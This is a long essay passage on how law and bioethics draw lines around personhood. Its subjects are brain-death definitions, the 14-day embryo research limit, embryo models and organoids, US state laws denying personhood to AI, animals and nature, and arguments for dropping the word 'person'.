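Doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later. They also had to rule out hypothermia and drugs such as barbiturates, both of which can make a living brain look dead.

Beecher's committee gave two reasons for the change. Hopeless cases were a burden on families and hospitals, and the old criteria caused controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplant. Neither reason shows that the patients are dead. The committee also said that an organ that can never work again is dead "for all practical purposes", but a person can be alive after her kidneys have died, and the committee did not explain why the brain is different.

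### *Defining Death*

By 1981, 27 states had passed laws that let doctors declare death based on the loss of brain function, though the wording varied widely. Connecticut's law applied only to organ transplants. Melanie Bacchiochi, who lost all brain function there in 1981, was not a donor, and a Connecticut medical journal commented that she was "Dead for transplantation, but not dead otherwise!" Her doctor was afraid to disconnect the ventilator because the law did not cover her.

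*Defining Death*, which a US presidential commission on medical ethics published that year, recounts her case to warn against separate definitions of death for separate purposes. Murder charges, inheritance, life insurance and a spouse's freedom to remarry all depend on whether someone has died. This is a reason not to give a word many working senses, at least where so many rules depend on the same fact. The commission suggested that lawmakers with a special need should create a different status instead of redefining "dead".

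It recommended the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law for the states. Under the Act, an individual is dead if either

1. circulation and breathing have stopped and cannot be restored, or
2. the whole brain, including the brainstem, has irreversibly lost all its functions.

Doctors must apply accepted medical standards. The drafters wrote "individual" because "person" can include a corporation.

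The commission distinguished four levels at which someone might define death, and thought that legislators should work only at the second:

| Level | Example | Who should settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | the soul departs, or personhood is lost | nobody needs to for this purpose |
| General standard | all brain functions have irreversibly ceased | legislators |
| Criteria | deep coma and no reflexes | the medical profession |
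| Tests | shining a light into the pupils | the medical profession |

The commission considered defining death as the loss of personhood but decided against it because philosophers, let alone doctors or the public, did not agree on what is essential to a person. Some accounts might also imply that severely senile patients were already dead. The commission also declined to rely on a theory of personal identity, since philosophers had failed for centuries to solve the problem of what such identity consists in.

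Critics have replied that philosophers who disagree about what is enough for personhood may still agree that some potential for thought is necessary. But defenders of the substance view would reject even that, because they think a permanently unconscious woman keeps her rational nature.

The commission argued instead on biological grounds that a living body organises and regulates itself, and dies when it stops being an integrated whole. The heart, lungs and brain are so interdependent that if one stops for good, the others soon stop too. On this view, heartbeat and breathing were always just signs of integration. A ventilator hides the loss of integration, so doctors need to examine the brain, which gives them "a new window on the same phenomenon".

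People with different concepts of death could accept the result. Someone who thinks death is the end of consciousness will agree that a patient with no brain function is dead, and someone who thinks it is the soul's departure can believe that the soul has gone. But some Orthodox Jews and Native Americans hold that a patient whose blood is still flowing is alive. The commission admitted that the Act could not be fully reconciled with this view, but it rejected a clause that would let patients choose their own standard, because other people's rights depend on whether someone is dead.

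Most earlier bills used the wording "shall be considered dead" for a patient without brain function. The commission preferred "is dead" because it did not want a legal fiction, and the older wording might suggest that the patient was still alive by some better standard. But this made the Act easier to attack, because a claim about what happens to bodies without working brains can be false, unlike a stipulation.

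### Death as the end of consciousness

The main rival is the higher-brain view, on which a person dies when consciousness is permanently lost. *The Terminus of the Self* (More, 1994) quotes the philosopher Karen Gervais, who argues that human death is the death of a person, and that a person ceases to exist when all mental life ends. On this view, a patient in a permanent vegetative state would be dead even though she breathes and opens her eyes, because she is aware of nothing.

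*In Defense of Brain Death* (Lizza, 2018) supports a view of this kind with an imaginary case. Suppose surgeons use machines to keep a headless body functioning. Lizza thinks this is plainly not a living human being. But a body with a dead brain may be no more integrated than the headless one, so it is not a living human being either. If the surgeons attach the severed head to another body and the patient wakes up, nobody has died when they then destroy the first body.

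This argument is good against the idea that working organs are enough to keep one of us alive. It is less effective for patients in a vegetative state, because it shows only that a conscious head is enough for survival, not that consciousness is necessary. Opponents can also reject its starting point, as Don Marquis and the neurologist Alan Shewmon do when they accept that the headless body is a living human organism.

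Lizza accepts that something is alive in a body with a dead brain, but denies that it is one of us. He thinks we cannot decide what counts as one of us from biology alone, and must also draw on moral and social considerations. New medical findings therefore threaten his position less than they did the commission's.

In *Defining Death*, the commission raised a practical objection to the higher-brain view by citing Karen Quinlan, who was still breathing unaided five years after doctors removed her ventilator. On that view, she was already dead and her family could have buried her. Higher-brain theorists could add a rule against burying a breathing body, but someone would then have to stop the breathing, and most people would call that killing. The commission also doubted that doctors could identify the parts of the brain that produce consciousness, or be certain that those parts had permanently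 stopped working.

### Bodies that kept going

The commission believed that a body without brain function could typically last no more than several days, even with intensive care. *Defining Death* itself describes a case that hints this estimate was too short. When five-year-old Matthew Bowman lost all brain function in Washington State, his doctor expected his heart to fail in 14 to 60 days.

In 1998 Shewmon published a collection of about 175 cases in which the body lasted at least a week after brain death. One boy's body lasted about twenty years. Patients declared brain-dead can go through puberty or carry a pregnancy (Advisory Board, 2022). It is hard to describe such a body as a set of organs that have stopped working together.

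A defender can say that the organs are integrated with one another but no longer form an organism *as a whole*, though she then has to explain what "as a whole" adds. The commission had already found it "not easy to discern precisely" why patients with a working brainstem are alive and those without one are not.

Another difficulty is that the Act requires *all* functions of the entire brain to have ceased. According to The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, about half of patients diagnosed as brain-dead still have a working hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps control how concentrated their urine is. A doctor can therefore follow the accepted tests correctly and declare someone dead who does not meet the legal definition. The commission had excluded cell activity that has no significance for the body as a whole, but controlling the body's water is a form of regulation, which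 the commission took to distinguish the living from the dead.

Legislators could fix this mismatch by requiring another test or by replacing "all functions" with a shorter list of functions, but neither change would explain why a body that survives for years is dead.

### New Jersey and the stalled revision

In 1991 New Jersey adopted the kind of exemption the commission had rejected. A doctor there may not use the brain standard if she has reason to believe doing so would violate the patient's religious beliefs. The patient is then legally alive until the heart and breathing stop.

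The commission had warned that differences between state laws might make a living patient legally dead on crossing a state border. The reverse happened to Jahi McMath. Doctors in California declared the 13-year-old dead in 2013, and her family moved her to New Jersey, where she was legally alive until 2018. Two neurologists later said that she had shown signs of consciousness. If they were right, the tests failed in her case, which would be a serious problem but not a reason to change what the tests are for.

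BioEdge's *UDDA and RUDDA* (2025) reports that most states have adopted the Uniform Determination of Death Act, but only two-thirds of them use its full wording.

In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, appointed a committee to revise the Act. As *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022) explains, the committee had to decide what to do about the hypothalamus and whether to replace "irreversible" with "permanent". In More's example, a patient's heart stops after doctors have agreed not to resuscitate him. His loss of consciousness is permanent because nobody will try to reverse it, but the doctors might easily be able to. The distinction matters more as medicine improves. Researchers at Yale restored some functions in the organs of pigs, including their brains, an hour after death.

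One proposal would have replaced the whole-brain standard with permanent coma, permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and permanent loss of brainstem reflexes. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Unacceptable Revisions to the Uniform Determination of Death Act* objected that this would let doctors declare people in a persistent coma dead. That is misleading because a patient would have to meet all three conditions, and many people in comas can breathe. But the center was right that some patients whose brains still partly work would be legally dead. Doctors already declare some of these patients dead, so the proposal would mostly have made the law match hospital practice.

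The committee stopped work in 2023. In an email quoted by Heartland Daily News, its leaders said they would "continue to hope mid-level principles will become apparent". They were looking for the kind of agreement that Sunstein describes, in which people accept a rule without agreeing on the deepest reasons for it. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on the Act's history, attributes the failure to the discovery that biological life can continue for years after brain death. The commissioners could then no longer rely on the original reason for the rule, and they could not agree on another.

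The revision had not resumed by 2026, and disputes over procedure have continued. Kentucky passed a law after a man opened his eyes on the way to the operating room where surgeons were to remove his organs (Brown, 2026, *What Kentucky's new organ donation law means for patients and families*). Anyone present can now have the procedure paused if the patient shows an "indication of life", which includes spontaneous movement, according to *New Kentucky law protects vulnerable people from organ harvesting*, an article on LifeSiteNews, a site opposed to the brain standard. The state's definition of death still requires the loss of all brain function. Because the spinal cord can move a limb without the brain, some pauses will involve patients who meet that definition. Others may reveal a mistaken diagnosis, which is a good reason to accept the delay.

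### Fourteen days

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978. Four years later the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules for the new techniques and for research on embryos.

The Warnock Report (1984) treats the question of when personhood begins as a mixture of factual and moral judgements. The committee therefore went straight to "how it is right to treat the human embryo". It concluded that embryos should have some legal protection, but not the same protection as a living child or adult. Researchers could use them under licence, but could not keep them alive for more than 14 days after fertilisation, not counting time spent frozen.

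The committee chose 14 days because of the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears at about day 15 and marks where the body will form. An embryo can split into identical twins until about then, so it is doubtful whether an earlier embryo is one individual. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested 17 days, when the nervous system begins to form. The committee accepted that no single stage of development was decisive but thought the public needed a precise limit.

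Three members dissented and opposed all research on embryos. They rejected the committee's change of question because they thought it wrong to do research that destroys a being that may be a person. Sandel's objection about abortion also applies here, because anyone who permits research on embryos up to 14 days old in effect assumes that a ten-day-old embryo is not the moral equal of a child.

Parliament adopted the 14-day limit in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. The Act forbids researchers from keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears. It adds that the streak *is to be taken* to have appeared by the end of 14 days, so an inspector only has to check a date. Other countries copied the limit.

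For about 25 years the 14-day rule hardly restricted researchers, because they could rarely keep an embryo alive for much more than a week. In 2016 two teams, in Britain and the United States, grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. The International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its ban on longer culture in 2021 and recommended public discussion and case-by-case review instead. The Health Council of the Netherlands proposed a 28-day limit in 2023. Britain's fertility regulator recommended the same limit the following year, but Parliament had not changed the law by the end of 2025.

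Supporters of a 28-day limit argue that many defects arise in the third and fourth weeks, and that scientists can study later stages using tissue donated after abortions. This is a good argument about the benefits of research, but it doesn't address whether a 20-day embryo has a stronger moral claim than a 10-day one. If twinning was the reason for the original limit, a later limit needs another reason, such as the embryo's lack of a nervous system developed enough to feel pain.

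### When a model counts as an embryo

Researchers can now grow stem cells into structures that resemble embryos, without using an egg or sperm. In 2023 a team in Israel described one with many features of a 14-day human embryo. A rule that counts days from fertilisation doesn't fit these structures, because fertilisation never happened and they may skip the earliest stages of development.

Some lawmakers and scientists define an embryo by what it could become. Australian law includes entities made without fertilisation if they have the potential to develop to the stage at which the primitive streak appears. Regulators there decided that one early type of embryo model met this definition. In 2023, Nicolas Rivron and colleagues proposed a more demanding definition, under which an embryo is a group of human cells that has the potential to form a foetus when given support that performs the functions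 of the placenta and womb.

These are capacity definitions, and they are difficult to apply because nobody is allowed to put a human embryo model into a womb to see whether it becomes a foetus. Rivron and colleagues suggest relying partly on evidence from animals. If models made from monkey cells produced healthy monkeys, researchers would have reason to treat similar human models as embryos. In 2023 a team in China transferred monkey models into monkeys. Some of the monkeys showed early signs of pregnancy, but no foetus developed.

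A model that could form a primitive streak but never a foetus is an embryo under the Australian definition but not the other. In 2025 the International Society for Stem Cell Research issued revised guidelines that rely on neither definition. They require oversight of all three-dimensional models and forbid transferring one to a womb or growing it towards viability. A research committee can follow these rules without deciding whether a model is an embryo.

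### Does a line for death fix a line for the beginning?

It can seem inconsistent to use the brain to decide when someone's life ends but not when it begins. A matching rule would start personhood with the first brain activity, several weeks after fertilisation. It might also include brain organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue that researchers grow from stem cells.

Kataoka, Lee and Sawai (2023), in *The legal personhood of human brain organoids*, examine an argument by Andrea Lavazza and Federico Gustavo Pizzetti that runs roughly as follows:

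1. In many countries, a natural person is legally dead when all activity in the brain has irreversibly stopped.
2. So a human brain with the relevant activity belongs to, or is, a living natural person.
3. Some organoids show activity comparable to that of a human brain.
4. So such an organoid may be a living natural person.

The second step does not follow from the first. Draining a car's fuel is enough to stop it, but fuel alone is not enough to make it move. Similarly, the loss of all brain function may be enough for death even if brain activity alone is not enough for life as a person.

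Kataoka and colleagues give two further objections. The first is that the brain matters to the legal standard because it integrates a body, and current organoids don't integrate anything. The second is that a natural person must be born, which the law usually understands as leaving a womb.

They expect both objections to weaken. Researchers have already joined organoids to muscle tissue and to simple eye-like structures that respond to light. Surgeons can take a foetus partly or wholly out of the womb, operate and put it back, which makes it unclear when birth happens. US federal law counts an infant as born alive at any stage of development if it breathes or has a heartbeat, so it doesn't require a very mature body.

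The point about infants is the weakest, because the law overlooks immaturity in a whole human being who has been born. That doesn't mean it would overlook immaturity in tissue connected to a few organs. The better question is what to do if researchers grew all the organs from the same stem cells and the organoid controlled them. Kataoka and colleagues doubt that this would differ clearly from cloning a human being, which many countries prohibit.

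The argument from consistency also fails for embryos under the commission's reasoning. An early embryo has no brain function, but nothing has *ceased*, so the Act does not make it dead. It also organises its own growth, so if life is integrated functioning, the embryo is alive well before it has a brain, and the commission's account supports an early beginning of life more than a late one. But a living organism need not be a person, and the commission took no position on that.

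The higher-brain view comes closer to requiring matching lines for death and the embryo. If a person stops existing when she loses the capacity for consciousness, it is natural to think that she did not exist before she had it. Lizza resists this inference by appealing to potential. A patient whose brain has been destroyed has no realistic prospect of consciousness, whereas people commonly assume that a healthy embryo has one, though Lizza says this assumption needs much more analysis. A higher-brain theorist can therefore treat the two ends of life differently if she thinks potential matters, but otherwise she should accept matching lines.

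### Why the lines lasted

The legal line for death lasted partly because people with different concepts of death could agree about most patients. It also affected few deaths. In the commission's survey of four hospitals, only about 8% of the patients who died could have been declared dead by the brain standard before their hearts stopped. Legislators left the tests to doctors, who could improve them without a new law. But the commission had claimed that the line followed a biological fact, and bodies that kept functioning long after brain death cast doubt on this. The line remains mainly because hospitals need one and nobody has found a replacement that enough people would accept.

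The Warnock committee presented the 14-day rule as a decision, so no discovery could refute it in the same way. The rule lasted while researchers had little use for keeping embryos past 14 days. Once they could grow embryos that long, keeping the rule meant giving up research, and people who had accepted 14 days as a compromise had reason to ask for different terms. Opponents of embryo research had never accepted the compromise, and they can now cite the proposed extension as evidence that the next limit will be temporary too.

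## Laws that declare what cannot be a person

Since 2022, four American states have passed laws declaring that certain kinds of thing, such as animals, rivers and AI systems, are not persons, whatever they can do. Such cases had hardly come up when the laws were passed. When legislators adopted a legal definition of death, by contrast, hospitals already had patients on ventilators whose status was in doubt.

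These laws stipulate by exclusion. They list what cannot be a person instead of setting a test, as a capacity definition does, so a chimpanzee that learned to talk about its past would still be excluded. The list is also only part of a definition, because a court can use it to rule that a river is not a person, but not to decide whether an embryo is one or to explain why a company is.

### Idaho, North Dakota and Utah

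In February 2022 Tammy Nichols, a Republican in the Idaho House of Representatives, introduced a bill to deny personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, recounts that she introduced a new version within a week. The first draft had threatened the personhood of human beings, who are animals, and of corporations, which are arguably inanimate objects. The statute reads: "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". It adds that this does not revoke the status of any corporation or other entity that Idaho law recognised before July 2022. Read literally, the addition may not cover a company founded later, though no court is likely to rule that way.

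Nichols told a committee that nobody in Idaho was seeking personhood for anything on the list, and that her bill was "proactive". The farming industry had brought the issue to her because it worried about rights for livestock. She said that an orangutan declared a person abroad had kept that status when she moved to Florida, and that a planned brothel in Texas was about to give its robots workers' rights. Liebman finds that an Argentine appeal court had already vacated the ruling that the orangutan was a person. The city of Houston had banned the brothel, and Liebman found no sign that anyone had proposed rights for the robots.

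North Dakota's 2023 bill originally went further than Idaho's by also denying personhood to corporations and government bodies. Legislators replaced the ban with a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's statutes. Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) still described the result as a ban on legal personhood for AI. But a ban limits what officials may do, while a general definition only sets how they read a word, and usually doesn't apply when a particular statute uses the word differently.

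Utah's 2024 statute is the most thorough. It provides that "a governmental entity may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" eleven kinds of thing, including artificial intelligence, bodies of water, land, plants, nonhuman animals, weather and astronomical objects. Governmental entities include courts, local councils and the legislature itself. One target was a campaign to make the shrinking Great Salt Lake a legal person. A student told legislators that 60% of Utahns in a survey supported a rights-based approach to protecting the lake. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings cases on behalf of animals, challenged the law in January 2025. A trial court dismissed the case that May without deciding whether the law was valid, because it held that courts could not hear the dispute.

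### The bills about machines

Artificial intelligence was almost an afterthought in these early laws, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), which counts bills in 12 states. Most of the newer ones are mainly about AI. Tennessee passed its law in April 2026, by 93 votes to 2 in the House. The legislation tracker FastDemocracy summarises it as excluding AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person" in the state's code. The draft on LegiPlex also defined "person" to include corporations.

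| State | What the law or bill excludes | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | AI, nonhuman animals, nature, objects | law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | general definition of "person" in place of a ban | law since 2023 |
| Utah | eleven listed kinds | law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | AI, software and machines | law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | AI | passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026, not law |
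| Ohio | AI, which it also declares non-sentient | not law |
| Missouri | Utah's list; also a declaration that AI is non-sentient | not law |
| Washington, South Carolina | Utah's list | not law |
| Wisconsin | AI, which it also declared non-sentient | not law |

In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, June 2026), Tony Rost, who directs an organisation called The Harder Problem, listed the bills in Ohio, Missouri, South Carolina and Washington as pending. He also listed Tennessee's as pending when it was already law, so some of the others may have lapsed by then.

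Legislators have copied from one another's bills. Washington's bill came after the city of Everett voted to give the Snohomish River legal rights, and the bill's sponsor wanted to stop what he called "a radical, anti-development agenda". His bill also covered AI because he copied Utah's list. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on the bills, reports that they met almost no organised opposition and that legislators got little advice from anyone who studies AI or consciousness.

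### A rule and a claim of fact

Ohio's House Bill 469 bars AI systems from having "any form of legal personhood". It also makes the quite different declaration that AI systems are "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law, and it prohibits anyone from considering them conscious or self-aware.

The ban on personhood is a rule, so it can be unwise but not false. Whether an AI system feels anything is a question of fact, which Ohio's legislators cannot settle by voting. The bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, seems to mean its declaration about sentience literally, since he says that AI systems will "forever and always be non-sentient". Legislators could instead mean it as a legal fiction, so that judges would proceed as if AI systems felt nothing, without having to believe it. British law uses such a fiction when it sets a date for the primitive streak in embryos. But embryologists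 can look for the streak, and the date is about right, whereas Claggett has no such check for sentience.

He may be right about present systems. Rost himself writes that none is a strong candidate for consciousness on any leading theory. But he also cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30% that AI systems would have some inner experience within a decade. If that estimate is roughly right, Ohio would be enacting a statement that has a fair chance of becoming false while the law is still in force.

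A separate clause makes the owner or user responsible for harm that an AI system causes, so the bill doesn't need that statement to assign responsibility. The statement would matter under other laws. If Ohio later banned cruelty to sentient beings, a court might have to hold that the ban covered no AI system, regardless of what researchers had found by then.

Rost fears that these laws may also discourage research. He compares them to a 1996 measure in which Congress barred a federal health agency from using its funds to promote gun control. The measure did not forbid research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96%. The comparison is weak, as he partly admits. The agency's own budget was at risk, whereas these states do not fund most AI research and their bills do not mention such research.

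### What the sponsors want

The most common practical reason for these laws is liability. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". Tennessee's sponsors mentioned robot chief executives, chatbots on election ballots and deaths linked to AI companions, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

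Others want to protect the special standing of human beings. Claggett appeals to the doctrine that God made only humans in his image, and adds that a donkey's ability to speak "does not make the donkey a human". Nichols complained that personhood for animals and AI would make their rights "coequal" with those of her children. Liebman replies that no advocate of personhood for animals, nature or AI has asked for identical rights. That answers Nichols, but Claggett would still object to even a modest right if it implied that a machine was the same sort of thing as a human.

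The most developed case for exclusion is Ehrett's (2026) brief for the Institute for Family Studies, *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*. He thinks a court could not hold an AI system meaningfully accountable, and would not even know what to hold accountable, because a chatbot is only an interface to a model running in many data centres. If AI systems were persons, he expects their developers would speak for them in public and gain political power. He also expects legal recognition to remove the remaining stigma from relationships with chatbots, and so to make people lonelier.

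His strongest argument is about disability. People who want personhood for AI usually point to its cognitive abilities. But if personhood depends on intelligence, and intelligence comes in degrees, then people with intellectual disabilities are lesser persons. A rule that assigns personhood by kind avoids this because it counts every human being equally. However, the argument applies only to using intelligence as the general test of who matters. A state could let AI agents hold property, as companies do, so that people harmed by the agents could collect damages, without implying anything about the worth of disabled people.

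Ehrett also describes a case that shows how little these laws might achieve. In 2024 the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued Character.AI, whose chatbot he had been using. The company argued that the First Amendment "protects speech, not just human speakers". The judge was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she did not permanently reject the argument. None of the exclusion laws would have blocked it, because the company did not claim that its chatbot was a person. Even if the company had relied on its own rights as a corporation, the state laws do not affect those rights. Nor can a state narrow the First Amendment by redefining a word. A law about companies' liability would be a more direct way to make them pay.

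He criticises Ohio's bill too, although he supports its purpose. He thinks its solemn denial that AI systems are conscious or can marry implies that they are the sort of thing that might be conscious or marry. Legislatures don't pass laws saying that hammers are not persons. Maynard had told reporters that AI should have no more rights than "a hammer would", which gives the point some support. But people have tried to marry chatbots, and not hammers, so legislators can have a reason for the ban without believing that a chatbot could consent.

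### Liebman's criticism

Liebman argues that Idaho's and Utah's laws fit neither of the leading theories of legal personhood. Under the orthodox theory, every holder of rights is a person. Both states require people to feed animals in their care and forbid them to torture animals. Liebman thinks these duties exist for the animals' own sake, which would give the animals rights and make them persons of a limited kind, but the statutes exclude animals from personhood. This conflict may be a stronger objection to the orthodox theory than to the statutes.

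The bundle theory sets no exact number of rights and duties that makes something a person, so Liebman tries three readings of the ban:

- Animals and machines may hold *none* of the items in the bundle. But animals already have some protection of life, and in Utah a pet can be the beneficiary of a trust.
- They may not hold *all* of them. But infants don't hold all of them either, so this leaves open almost everything that anyone has proposed.
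- They may not hold *enough* of them to be persons. Then a judge has to guess whether, for example, a sentient robot could have a right to electricity but not to property.

On a simpler reading, which would avoid these problems, the laws only forbid officials to treat an animal, river or machine as a "person" under rules that use that word. A judge could then enforce a cruelty law but could not let an elephant sue for its freedom. Michael Kennedy, a Utah senator, apparently understood the bill this way, because he said that the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake a right to "be functional" without making it a person. But the Utah statute defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or other person, which suggests that officials may not grant the rights themselves. Idaho's statute does not define the term. North Dakota instead defines "person" for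 the purpose of reading statutes, which expresses the simpler idea better than either.

Corporations are a more awkward problem. Walt Brooks, who sponsored Utah's law, said it identifies personhood "as a human being, and that's it", yet corporations remain legal persons in Utah. When an Idaho senator asked Nichols to reconcile denying personhood to other nonhuman things with granting it to corporations, she answered only that her bill would not affect corporations. Liebman concludes that the word "person" is being stretched and narrowed to suit political values. He adds that "person means human being" is circular as a theory because it names the members of a group without saying what qualifies them.

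A legislator can answer the charge of circularity by pointing out that a statute setting the voting age works without containing a theory of maturity. She could also say that the law exists for human beings, so its persons are human beings and the organisations through which they act. This principle explains the exception for companies. But people will also act through AI agents, and she would have to explain why a company run by a program may own a house when the program may not. Ohio's bill at least addresses this by barring AI systems from serving as directors or officers, while the laws in Idaho and Utah do not.

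### Happy the elephant

A court can also draw the line by species, as New York's highest court did in 2022. The Nonhuman Rights Project had asked for a writ of habeas corpus, the traditional remedy for unlawful detention, to free an elephant called Happy from the Bronx Zoo, relying on evidence of what elephants can do. The majority accepted that elephants are impressively intelligent and deserve compassion, but held that such abilities do not determine who can use the writ. It reasoned that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings because they are human. Two judges dissented.

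The court's reasoning in Happy's case avoids a problem in New York's earlier chimpanzee decision, which relied on the capacity to bear legal duties, a capacity infants also lack. The court did not need to explain why infants qualify as persons, but it owed some explanation of why being human matters so much. One of its judges, writing earlier about the chimpanzees, had called the treatment of intelligent animals "a deep dilemma of ethics and policy".

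Utah's law would have produced the same result for Happy the elephant, but the New York court ruled after hearing the evidence, and two judges wrote dissents. Its decision concerned one remedy, and a later court could distinguish or overrule it. A Utah judge could not recognize an elephant as a person even if the judge found the case for doing so overwhelming.

Courts often say that legislators should decide whether to extend personhood to animals. Liebman thinks the debates in Idaho and Utah show why judges should not defer so readily, because the Idaho sponsor's examples were wrong and the sponsors in both states misdescribed what their opponents wanted. His criticism of these two debates is fair, but it doesn't show that judges would generally do better, and voters can at least remove legislators who get it wrong.

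### Is a rule by kind more neutral?

A rule based on kind is much easier to apply than one based on capacity. It requires no test of self-awareness, which a chatbot might pass by imitating what people write and some human beings might fail. People who disagree about souls, brains and life stories can still agree on whether a being is a human or an elephant.

They may still disagree about whether to use the rule. Someone who thinks an elephant's mind gives it a claim to liberty cannot accept a law that makes its mind irrelevant, just as an opponent of abortion cannot accept one that makes the foetus's humanity irrelevant. While Claggett supports the rule because of a doctrine about God, a secular legislator could support the same bill because it keeps courts out of disputes they handle badly, and the bill might then pass with votes from both. But only people who already expect to like the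 result would agree in this way.

A state can also take a side on moral status directly, through its choice of which kinds of beings to count as persons. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, the states that deny personhood to AI have also declared embryos to be persons. The article suggests that anyone who relies on an embryo's potential should apply the same reasoning to AI, which may also come to share human characteristics. The comparison doesn't quite work, because an embryo can itself grow into an adult, whereas today's chatbot will not grow into its successor. Still, an embryo has fewer mental abilities than a mouse, so a state that includes embryos and excludes all animals has plainly adopted a view about what makes beings matter morally.

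It can also be unclear whether something belongs to an excluded kind. Ohio's definition of AI covers any software that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions" such as problem solving, and Ehrett thinks it covers nearly everything in computing "from calculators on up". A brain organoid is living human tissue, so it is not AI or a nonhuman animal, and it is hardly inanimate. If researchers connected one to a computer, a court in Idaho would have to decide which part of the combination it was judging, and would probably end up asking what the thing could feel or do.

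A law that excludes a whole kind of entity therefore avoids the metaphysical dispute only where the case for the law depends little on how that dispute is resolved. Most people could accept a law that no AI system may vote, because the danger of copied voters is the same whether or not the copies are conscious. AI Frontiers recommends narrow bans like this on voting or marriage. Justifying a ban on every right for every future system requires the further assumption that no such system could ever be wronged.

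### What a review clause would have to say

Rost mainly objects that none of these laws provides for revision. They have no expiry date or procedure for considering new evidence, and they treat all present and future systems alike. His claim that they close the question permanently is too strong, because a legislature can repeal its own statute by an ordinary vote. But legislators rarely revisit a law unless something forces them to, and judges must apply it in the meantime.

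He proposes that a law like Oklahoma's should expire after ten years unless legislators renew it. Its supporters would lose little if the ban lapsed, because AI systems have no legal rights under existing American law and would still have none. Judges would only regain the power to consider a claim. But legislators can renew a law without looking at anything new.

His other proposal is a trigger. If a body such as the US National Academies reported that scientific understanding of AI's "cognitive states" had materially changed, the legislature would have to review the ban. To make this work, the drafters would have to specify at least:

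- who makes the finding, and who can ask for one;
- what finding is enough, for instance a realistic possibility that a certain class of systems is sentient;
- which parts of the ban the finding reopens;
- how long legislators have to respond, and what the law is if they do nothing.

"Materially changed" is too vague for the second item, because understanding would also have changed if scientists became surer that AI systems feel nothing, which is no reason to reconsider the ban. The third item matters because a finding of sentience would be relevant to protection from cruelty but hardly relevant to voting. For property and contracts, legislators would need to know whether penalties influence an AI agent's behaviour and whether victims can find anyone else to sue, and National Academies reports on consciousness might never answer either question.

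Britain's law on animal sentience names the kinds of animal it covers, but ministers can add other invertebrates without a new Act. The law also sets up an expert committee, which reports on whether the government has considered animals' welfare. Rost praises it for setting up this committee instead of legislating which species qualify, although the Act does specify which animals it covers. An amendable list would also suit a ban on AI personhood, provided that the legislature said what evidence would justify removing a system from the list of exclusions.

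A clause that specifies what evidence would reopen the question of machine personhood has to name a capacity. If it reopens the question when a system is probably sentient, it makes sentience relevant, and the exclusion of machines as a kind becomes a presumption that evidence can overturn. Legislators who chose the exclusion because tests of machine minds are unreliable could accept such a clause, since they can demand better tests first. Claggett could not accept it, because he thinks no ability would make a machine a person. He might agree to an expiry date, which commits nobody to a view about what would count as evidence.

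## Keeping, redefining or dropping the word "person"

Ohio's legislators did not need to mention personhood to bar AI systems from marrying or running companies. Some bioethicists similarly want hospitals and research committees to decide how to treat patients, embryos and animals without asking whether they are persons.

### Blumenthal-Barby's case against the word

*The End of Personhood* (Blumenthal-Barby 2023) criticises a habit bioethicists acquired in the 1970s. When they meet an unfamiliar kind of being, they ask what it has in common with persons and then infer what people owe it. She thinks this is unhelpful at best and harmful at worst. The American Journal of Bioethics printed her article in January 2024, and it drew 25 commentaries.

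One of her arguments is that the concept of personhood begs the question. A theorist assumes that human adults matter, picks out the features that seem to explain why, and tests other beings for those features. An octopus that can suffer but never reflects on itself fails the test before anyone asks what suffering is like for it. But every theory of moral status has to start from cases people feel sure about, and DeGrazia and Millum start from the case of a beaten bird. Her objection is fair against writers who think only persons matter, but less fair against DeGrazia and Millum, who count the interests of every sentient being.

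She also argues that the concept does harm. Fletcher used his version to say that people with the most severe intellectual disabilities were not human. Even asking whether someone is a person can hurt. She reports that in a study she helped to run, relatives and clinicians caring for minimally conscious patients found questions about personhood puzzling and offensive. The philosopher Hilde Lindemann, whose sister Carla died at 18 months, writes that if you had asked her family whether Carla was a person, they "would have pitied you for being a philosopher".

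A claim that offends people can still be true, just as an accurate prognosis can upset a family. Blumenthal-Barby's better point is that bioethicists are supposed to guide people through hard decisions, and can't do so with a concept those people find incomprehensible.

Finally, she argues that many new cases fit the concept badly. If researchers put human nerve cells into a mouse's brain, hardly anyone would call the mouse a person, but the committee reviewing the experiment would still need to know whether the mouse suffers more than other mice.

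So she wants bioethicists to ask directly how we ought to treat a being, and why. They can draw on narrower concepts, such as sentience, interests and "recognition respect", which means treating someone as her standing requires, whether or not we admire her. Dropping "person" does not settle disagreements about the answers, but it makes clear what they are about. For example, according to a note in *The End of Personhood*, it is hard to imagine a being with interests but no feelings, whereas the philosopher Gwen Bradford thinks a robot without feelings could have interests because it has plans.

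The proposal applies only to bioethics. Blumenthal-Barby takes no firm position on whether lawyers or metaphysicians need the word, but she suspects that "moral agent" would often work instead.

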